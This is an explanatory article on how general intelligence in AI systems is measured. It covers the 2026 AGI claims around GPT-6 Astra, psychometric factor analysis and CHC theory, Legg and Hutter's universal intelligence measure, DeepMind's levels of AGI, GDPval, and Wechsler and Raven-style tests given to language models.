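# Measuring general intelligence in AI systems: breadth, efficiency and social competence

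## What general intelligence tests try to measure

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with the general range of human cognitive ability, rather than one that only plays chess or reads X-rays. A general intelligence test for AI is meant to score how close a system comes to that range. Researchers have proposed many such tests but haven't agreed on one. They disagree about which tasks to include, how to combine the results, how much credit to give a system for learning quickly, and whether to count skill in dealing with people.

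In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. The goal is older and was once much broader. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Machines continued to struggle with physical objects, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions then dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

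### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI, an Nvidia customer, trained Astra on Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

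According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither Huang's statement nor Brockman's specified a definition of AGI, a test or a threshold of evidence. This is clearly true of Huang's post. He had told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI already existed, but he was using a modest working definition, which R&D World describes as an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. It is less clear for Brockman's statement, because The Next Web attributes to him one of OpenAI's own descriptions of AGI, systems that are generally smarter than humans.

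That formula gives a tester little to work with. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* which humans it refers to, what the system must be smarter at, and with which tools. OpenAI's charter instead refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Johnson objects that wages, regulation and institutions determine what counts as valuable, so the threshold for intelligence would move with the labour market. Brockman himself called AGI "this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise.

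The AGI Society, which supports a journal and a conference on the subject, compared Astra's public results with a varied list of tests that researchers had proposed. The list includes Alan Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. It also includes the coffee test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Other entries cover video games, robotics, driving, and ten tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen. They would take success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

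The society found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Astra had public results, many of them strong, on several dimensions that researchers have proposed as components or signs of general intelligence. It had not been directly evaluated on others, and for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test the society cited evidence from earlier GPT models. The society also distinguished Astra from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The internal model's work can therefore be used to support a claim that OpenAI has built AGI, but not a claim that Astra is AGI.

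The comparison leaves Brockman and Huang's claim unsupported on the untested dimensions, but it does not refute the claim, because a missing test is not evidence of failure. The list also includes abilities that do not always occur together. A model with no body cannot make coffee, however good it is at mathematics, and a robot that makes excellent coffee may be useless at software.

Astra's most quoted test is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) made up of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reports record scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but declines to call the model AGI, because the games have closed, deterministic rules and the real world does not. Marcus was blunter, replying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester made the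 opposite complaint. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts and argues that several of Marcus's ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Both complaints are fair, and both arose because nobody had agreed on a standard before the results came in.

### How mental tests work in people

Psychologists have spent more than a century trying to measure general intelligence in people, and several of the proposals for AI borrow from their work. They started from the observation that people who do well on one kind of test, such as vocabulary, also tend to do well on others, such as number series or puzzles with coloured blocks. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single factor, which he called *g*, lies behind these correlations.

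Factor analysis is the statistical method for extracting such a factor. It treats each person's score on a test as the sum of two parts:

score on test *i* = *λᵢ* × *g* + *uᵢ*

Here *λᵢ*, the test's loading, is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and *uᵢ* is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another and with *g*, and all scores are on a common scale, then the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. The loadings can then be calculated from the correlations. Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with number series and 0.48 with blocks, and number series correlates 0.42 with blocks. The squared loading of vocabulary is then 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for blocks. The average of the three squared loadings is about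 0.5, so *g* accounts for about half of the variation in these scores.

A single factor can usually reproduce the correlations among three tests exactly, so an exact fit proves little. With four tests, there are six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit.

Even a good fit doesn't show what causes the pattern. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in the 1910s that tests would produce the same pattern if each drew on an overlapping sample of many small, independent abilities, with no single general ability behind it. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that IQ tests reflect current cultural values and conditions. Teenagers today can pass calculus, which was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but he said this doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley,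 denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She argues that abilities can work against each other, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but plan badly.

These objections are about what *g* is and do not cast doubt on the correlations. Applying *g* to AI is also difficult because it summarises differences across a population of test-takers. A single model's results cannot reveal a general factor, any more than a single person's can. Whether one appears across many AI systems is a separate empirical question.

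Most psychologists who design tests now use a more detailed model, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the three psychologists whose work it combines. It arranges human abilities in three layers. General ability is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. Each broad ability divides into narrow ones, such as induction, associative memory or spatial scanning (finding a path through a maze by eye). *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes an AGI score based on CHC theory, reports that almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-to-one have moved towards CHC designs since the late 1990s.

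The bottom layer, the narrow abilities, is useful for testing AI. A system with a poor memory may still pass a long reading task by searching the text again for every question, and a single score for the task would hide the weakness. *A Definition of AGI* therefore measures each narrow ability separately, with the kinds of test psychologists use on people.

CHC theory overlooks some abilities that matter when testing a machine. Psychologists derived it from differences between people, so it barely covers abilities that nearly everybody has to much the same degree, and a machine may lack one of these. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

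### What a score stands for

Reasoning ability is a *construct*, a quality that testers want to measure but can only infer, as a teacher infers reading comprehension from a pupil's answers about a passage. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. A spelling test has little construct validity as a measure of reading comprehension, because pupils can spell words they do not understand. A poorly chosen measure can do harm. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of defining happiness as the number of times a person smiles per day, and argues that a loose idea of happiness would be more useful.

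Scores also need a point of comparison. An IQ score compares a person with a *norm group*, the sample of people whose results set the scale. If 34 correct answers is one standard deviation above the average for a sample of the same age, it corresponds to an IQ of 115, higher than about 84% of that sample. AI testers more often use a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the system. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. On a level that most players did not complete, the baseline therefore describes only the few who did.

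*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data, as when a system has been trained on last year's bar exam and its answers. Mitchell objects to giving such exams to machines because one cannot tell from the score whether the machine recalled its training data or used flexible ability. Examiners assume that a person who passes has much other competence, but that assumption may be false for a machine. The usual remedy is a *held-out test*, whose items stay private so that developers cannot train on them, such as a mathematics contest whose organisers lock away the problems until the exam. This does not fully solve the problem, because developers can still train a system on thousands of puzzles of the same general type.

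### Breadth, efficiency and social competence

Proposals for measuring general intelligence in AI score three different things, and some mix them. *Breadth* is how many kinds of task a system can do to a stated standard. *Efficiency* is how little experience or computing it needs to learn or solve something new. *Social competence* is how well it understands people and deals with them. A system can score high on one of these and low on another.

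| Invented result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of office task done to a competent adult's standard, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Practice rounds needed to learn an unfamiliar card game | 400 | 12 |
| Conversations in which the system works out what the other person wants, out of 50 | 27 | 41 |

System A has greater breadth, while System B learns the game with a small fraction of the practice A needs and reads people better. The social result can't be inferred from the other two, since the systems would be just as believable if their social scores of 27 and 41 were swapped. An insurance office with a hundred routine jobs to hand over would choose A. A laboratory that changes its instruments every month would probably be better off with B, even though B can do less at first.

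So which system is more generally intelligent depends on what the measure is for. OpenAI's charter definition favours A because it stresses performance at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which gives B a strong claim. Neither definition mentions social competence, though Minsky's machine was supposed to manage office politics. Johnson makes a related criticism, that the charter definition ranks productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge.

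### The decisions a test builder faces

A test builder usually starts by deciding which tasks count, such as whether to include making coffee or only work at a screen. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six levels of AI ability, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", but according to Scientific American they did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must master to count as general. Without those details, two testers could place the same model on different levels.

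The builder then has to choose the test items. Items borrowed from human intelligence tests come with decades of data on people but have a high risk of contamination, while new items require collecting human results from scratch. The builder also has to decide how to combine the results. A system that scores 100 in mathematics and 0 in memory averages 50, the same as a system that scores 50 in both. If those two systems don't deserve the same total, the builder can publish only the separate scores.

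Efficiency can be measured in worked examples, moves in a game, computing time or money, and a system can use little of one but a lot of another. Test conditions matter just as much, above all the *harness*, the software that handles a model's memory, tools and instructions. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize switched from its standard harness to one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

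Anyone building a test that includes social competence has to choose between written questions about what the characters in a story believe and live exchanges with people, who react, take offence and change their minds. Written questions are cheap and easy to mark. Live exchanges test social competence more directly, but no two are alike, so it is hard to compare systems.

The last step is validation, which can force the builder to revise any of the earlier choices. The builder has to show that the score measures the ability it is named after, for example by checking whether systems with high total scores also do better on new tasks that were not used to design the test.

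## Choosing which tasks count

A test of general intelligence measures ability across a range of tasks, and the choice of range affects which systems do best. Researchers have proposed three ranges: every environment a computer could simulate, the abilities people have, and the work employers pay for.

### Every environment a computer could simulate

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) sets out the broadest range of tasks. They wanted to put flies, dogs, people and chatbots on one scale. IQ was unsuitable because it depends on a norm group, and the population of machines changes with every new product. They surveyed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

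An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because, like an animal in training, a program that does not understand language cannot be told the goal. They require the rewards from any one environment to total at most 1, so an agent's expected total there, written *V*, also lies between 0 and 1.

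The measure covers every environment that a computer program could produce, including those with random events. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all carry equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

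To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has a high one. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which gives the formula:

universal intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

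Suppose that only three environments existed, with these invented values:

| Environment | *K* in bits | Weight, 2^(−*K*) | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Switch | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.250. Agent B scores 0.125 from the Lever, 0.1 from the Switch and about 0.031 from the Maze, for a total of 0.256. B scores slightly higher overall, even though A is perfect in the most heavily weighted environment.

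Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores near the bottom of the scale by the same arithmetic. It gets a very high reward at chess but almost none elsewhere, and chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after each observation. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

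This approach is attractive because nobody has to draw up a list of tasks that might reflect one culture's or one species' idea of what is clever. The scale also extends far beyond human ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it, treating progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score.

The score has to be hypothetical because nobody can compute *K*. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this, and compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but if mathematicians had defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all. AI developers exploit a similar weakness when they train systems on the style of a known benchmark.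 The comparison is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't give testers a test they can run.

### The choice of reference machine

A more damaging objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which is set by the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the program. Suppose that a different machine produces the Switch in 2 bits and the Lever in 3. A's score falls to 0.125 and B's rises to 0.294, although neither agent has changed. The ranking can change too. On a machine that needs only 1 bit for the Lever, with the Switch at 3 and the Maze at 5 as before, A outscores B by 0.500 to 0.381.

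For many uses of *K*, the choice of machine makes little difference. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to *K*. But *K* is in the exponent of the formula, so ten extra bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

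*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter start with any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing. They construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the player makes the same moves as that agent, but gives no further reward after the first different move. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it dominates the sum. On that machine, the do-nothing agent scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. A similar construction puts AIXI close to zero by giving most of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first move ends all reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

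Nobody has found a satisfactory rule for excluding such machines as rigged, though Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. One attempt ranked universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that translate easily to and from a standard one, but choosing the standard raises the same problem.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula's weights on those environments. If that is right, finding a natural reference machine would not fix the formula.

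### Sampling environments

The practical reply is to choose one simple machine and see whether the results look sensible. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) did this with a score called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Its environments are programs in a tiny language with eight basic symbols, plus an added instruction for random events. The software generates programs at random, discards those that run too long, and lets the agent interact with each of the others. Every extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so a plain average of the agent's rewards already gives short programs their extra weight without calculating *K*. The software also runs each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

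Legg and Veness tested six agents, from one that acted at random to MC-AIXI, a runnable approximation of AIXI. They used 10,000 samples for each agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. When agents had 100,000 rounds in each environment, they ranked in the order the researchers had expected, with MC-AIXI first. With fewer rounds, all the learning agents did worse, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. Small changes to the machine, such as using more symbols or swapping the order of reward and observation, did not change the overall pattern.

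So sampled programs can give a usable score, at least for small learning algorithms. There is less evidence about the reference machine, because Legg and Veness tried only one. They found it somewhat reassuring that it was the first one they had thought of trying.

Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would beat some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. Legg and Veness describe a related test in which people did no better than a simple algorithm, and suspect that the test's randomly patterned environments suited the algorithm. Such a test may measure something worth knowing, but it would be a strange measure of AGI in the usual sense, because people would have no special advantage over a program that nobody calls generally intelligent.

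Social competence contributes almost nothing to the score. A program that simulates even a simple conversation partner would probably run to thousands of bits, and each extra bit halves a task's weight, so its weight would be negligible next to that of a ten-bit number game. Legg and Hutter say that emotion and creativity matter to their measure only as far as they affect an agent's rewards. That is consistent, but because the weights are fixed in advance, any particular social situation can have only a tiny effect on the score.

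As a remedy, Legg and Veness suggest a more complex reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Environments that resemble the real world would then have shorter programs and carry more weight. But the machine's designer would still be choosing tasks when deciding which parts of the world to build in.

### The range of human abilities

Most definitions of AGI mention people, and many test builders start from what people can do. This gives them a finite list of abilities and a standard that readers recognise. CHC theory supplies one such list, which *A Definition of AGI* uses for its ten-domain score. Legg and Hutter object that such lists reflect what people consider important in human intelligence. For instance, some intelligence tests include remembering digits and doing sums, which are trivial for a computer.

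*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to turn the human range into a scale. Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind, was one of its authors. The scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
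| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

In a sample of 200 professional translators, a Competent system has to match or beat about 100 of them, an Expert system about 180 and a Virtuoso system about 198. The choice of comparison group makes a large difference. Someone who speaks a little Spanish may translate better than most adults in a country where few people speak it, but worse than every professional. The upper levels also need large samples, because with only 20 translators a tester cannot tell the 99th percentile from the best translator in the sample.

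The scale rates the quality of a system's work separately from its breadth. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes the levels as a grid, with performance on one axis and generality on the other. Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are narrow systems at the Virtuoso level. The 2024 version lists no general system at that level. Without this separation, an excellent chess program might seem closer to AGI than a mediocre assistant that can help with most office work.

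The grid, however, has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise it for treating generality as a yes-or-no property. They propose a scale with five levels instead, from an agent confined to a single task to one that can handle the full range of human cognitive tasks. They grade generality separately from autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of an agent's goals.

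Three hypothetical products show what the extra levels add. One plays chess, another prepares every kind of tax return, and a third does 60 of 100 kinds of office task. On the grid, the chess and tax programs fall in the same column, and a tester has to decide whether 60 is enough to call the office assistant general. With a five-level scale, the tester can put each product at a different level and record progress when the assistant goes from 60 kinds of task to 80. The ratings still depend on how the tester divides tasks into domains. A system that drafts contracts and argues appeals covers one domain if law counts as a single domain, but two if contracts and litigation are separate.

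Neither scale includes a list of tasks, but DeepMind has since begun to fill that gap. Its paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the levels as a first step and adds a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

The levels mainly grade how well a system performs, so a model that needed a million examples to learn translation could still be rated an Expert translator. François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, the basis of the ARC tests, instead focuses on how efficiently a system learns.

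### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is practical because governments already list occupations and the activities each involves, and wages roughly indicate how much each activity matters. Employers and finance ministries also care more about whether a system can do a bookkeeper's work than about its score on a puzzle.

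GDPval, OpenAI's test of such work, is named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the nine sectors that contribute most to US output and 44 occupations within them. They built tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and the tasks cover most of the activities that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

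In one of them, the model acts as an audio technician for a touring band. It must produce a one-page stage plan as a PDF, with icons for the amplifiers, microphones and monitors, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The brief has many details that are easy to miss. For example, the drummer sings but does not use in-ear monitors, so needs a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position, and the bass player also brings an accordion.

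GDPval compares the model's work with a professional's and reports how often the model wins or ties. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. By the time of the 2025 paper, the best models were approaching the professionals' level, and later results put the top model at roughly 74%. Because ties count as successes, 50% is a slightly generous threshold for matching professionals. A model can reach it with 40 wins, 10 ties and 50 losses.

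In April 2026 GPT-5.5 set a GDPval record, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). When OpenAI launched its successor in July, it reported ratings on GDPval-AA, a different version of the test that the testing company Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's tasks (*GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Models get a web browser and a command line, and a judge compares the work of two models without knowing which model produced which. In the first version the judge was an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis turns the comparisons into ratings using the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player will win.

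GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Astra would lose about 56% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped working too soon. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post include neither GDPval nor GDPval-AA.

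The newest ranking, in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, includes models from November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about ±26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. No OpenAI model is in the top fifteen. OpenAI's July figures, 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, can't be compared with these scores because Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the ratings in September.

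A rating of 1866 implies that Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating Artificial Analysis fixes at 1600. The ranking contains only models, so it can't show how often Opus would beat a human technician or accountant. OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform humans, so the older win rate is more relevant to it, even though newer models have overtaken the ones that rate covers.

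Both versions score finished work. The 44 occupations include social workers and concierges, who spend much of their time with people, but a model can do well on GDPval without calming an angry guest or gaining a family's trust. OpenAI has acknowledged this gap and, according to BusinessGhana, plans tests that cover more industries and interactive work.

Money is also an unreliable sign of generality because narrow products can be worth a great deal. The software that chooses which advertisements to show beside search results helps to earn billions of dollars a year, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as booking a hotel room. A system could meet Jensen Huang's standard of a billion-dollar app with one lucky product. OpenAI's charter avoids this problem by requiring success at *most* economically valuable work.

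The definition therefore depends on how one measures "most". Suppose a system can do tasks that account for 40% of working hours but 55% of wages. It can do most of the work measured by wages, but not by hours. If competition from the system then drove down pay for those tasks, their share of wages could fall below half, and the system would no longer qualify as AGI even though its abilities had not changed.

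## Using human intelligence tests on AI systems

A tester can give an AI system an IQ test instead of collecting job tasks or generating random programs. Psychologists have already written the questions and recorded how thousands of people answered them, so the system's score can be compared with human scores. That comparison depends on facts about people, several of which are not true of language models.

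### How an IQ score works

The first IQs were ratios. A 12-year-old who performed like a typical 10-year-old had an IQ of 10 ÷ 12 × 100 = 83. Ratios make no sense for adults, because a typical 40-year-old does not score twice as high as a typical 20-year-old. Modern tests instead compare people with a norm group of about their own age. The psychologist subtracts the group's average from the person's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread. The result, *z*, gives the IQ:

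IQ = 100 + 15*z*

Suppose people aged 25 to 29 average 50 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 8. Someone of that age who gets 66 right has a *z* of 2 and an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the group. In an age group that averages 58 with the same standard deviation, 66 correct answers would give an IQ of 115.

The best-known test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS). A trained examiner gives it to one person at a time, following fixed instructions. In Digit Span, the examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it forwards, backwards or in numerical order. In Similarities, the person explains how two things, such as a kite and an airplane, are alike. Picture Completion involves identifying what is missing from an image, and Coding involves copying symbols as quickly as possible. Scores on each subtest have an average of 10 and a standard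 deviation of 3. The fourth edition, WAIS-IV, combines them into four index scores on the IQ scale, for verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed, all of which are needed to calculate a full-scale IQ.

The scale is least reliable at the top because so few people score there. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or higher. The American norm sample for the WAIS-IV had 2,200 people of all ages, so about three of them should have scored that high.

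### What testers take for granted about people

An examiner assumes that the person taking the test can hear the questions and answer them at a normal speed. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking. He could answer only slowly and with special equipment, so he would have done badly on a conventional test, but nobody would have taken the result as a measure of his intelligence.

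Human intelligence tests often overestimate the abilities of language models. A person who repeats nine digits has to remember them after the examiner stops speaking. A model receives the digits as text, which stays in its input while it writes the answer, so the task is closer to copying. Examiners also assume that the person has not studied the questions, but a model's training data may include them.

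Most importantly, using human intelligence tests means assuming that anyone who does well on a couple of hours of puzzles also has the many abilities the test leaves out. A machine can do well without having those abilities, just as it can pass the bar exam without the other abilities a lawyer needs.

### A program of 960 lines

Sanghi, a student at Monash University in Australia, and Dowe, a computer scientist there, wrote a deliberately simple program that could pass IQ tests. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes its code, about 960 lines that identify the type of question from keywords and then apply a fixed rule. For a number series, the program checks for constant differences, constant ratios, Fibonacci sequences and other common patterns. For a question such as which two letters complete *ma*, *fa* and *chara*, it searches a word list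 until it finds *de*.

The program scored between 59 and 112.5 on twelve IQ tests, with an average of 96. It averaged about 106 on the eight tests from the psychologist Hans Eysenck and 78 on the other four. It did worst where questions required general knowledge or an understanding of language. People reformatted most of the questions for it by hand. When it could not handle a question at all, as with pictures, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for a random guess.

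The average of 96 therefore depends heavily on which tests were chosen. Even so, the program, an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, beat the average person on some of the tests, although it could do nothing except answer a few types of puzzle.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the ARC puzzles, describes the general problem that developers can work out the abstract form of a test question themselves and write the solution into a program. Thomas Evans did this in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program for geometric analogies. When a program is built this way, its answers reflect the programmer's intelligence. Modern language models do not contain such hand-written rules, but training on thousands of similar puzzles can have much the same effect.

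### Wechsler tests of language models

Early trials of language models were informal. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, the tester copied questions from an older version of the WAIS into ChatGPT, without the usual spoken introductions. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, followed the manual more closely. They turned WAIS-IV questions into prompts for ten models, had two clinical psychologists mark the answers, and compared the results with those of people aged 25 to 29. They kept instructions such as "Listen", and some models replied that they were listening or that they could not hear.

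The researchers left out the processing-speed subtests because they saw no way to give them to a model faithfully, so none of the models received a full-scale IQ. Four of the ten show the pattern:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |
| Gemini Nano | 89 | 95 | not tested |

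Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three scores were very uneven, so their average of 124 is misleading. Its verbal score was 64 points above its perceptual one, a gap that only about 0.2% of the norm sample showed, and it was in the bottom 0.1% at noticing what was missing from a picture. The norms are little help in interpreting these results, because hardly any people have a similar profile.

A single subtest can mislead. Gemini Nano, a small model for phones, repeated nine digits forwards, the longest string in the test, but only three backwards. About 1% of people have a gap that wide, so an examiner who knew only the first result would reasonably have expected Nano to do well backwards too.

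Those models are now old, and their successors do much better with images. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, wrote 428 new questions modelled on Wechsler subtests, some of them far too hard for people. The longest digit and letter strings have 1,600 items. Three Gemini models, in order of release, got these percentages right on four of the nine subtests:

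| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing scales described in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Balancing scales shown in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest that the models' architecture may limit their visual reasoning. This is hard to accept for the scales problems, because their own results show that the newest model does equally well with words and pictures. It is still weaker on the other two visual subtests, though it has improved on both. They call their test the Artificial Intelligence Quotient Benchmark, but its scores are not IQs because they compare models with an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rather than with a human norm group.

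### Raven-style matrices

The pattern questions descend from Progressive Matrices, a test that the British psychologist John Raven published in the 1930s. Each question shows a grid with one empty box, and the person chooses the shape that completes it. Because the puzzles need almost no language or schooling, psychologists often use them to measure reasoning about new problems. A fairly easy one might look like this:

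| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 white triangle | 2 grey triangles | 3 black triangles |
| Row 2 | 1 grey circle | 2 black circles | 3 white circles |
| Row 3 | 1 black square | 2 white squares | ? |

Along each row, the shape stays the same, the number of shapes goes up by one, and each box has a different shade. The answer is three grey squares. Harder puzzles use more rules or less obvious ones.

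AI researchers need many more puzzles than any human test contains, so in 2019 Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated matrices with eight answer choices each. Their software made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. For the puzzle above, it might have offered these choices:

- three grey squares
- one grey square
- two grey squares
- three black squares
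- three white squares
- three grey circles
- three grey triangles
- three grey pentagons

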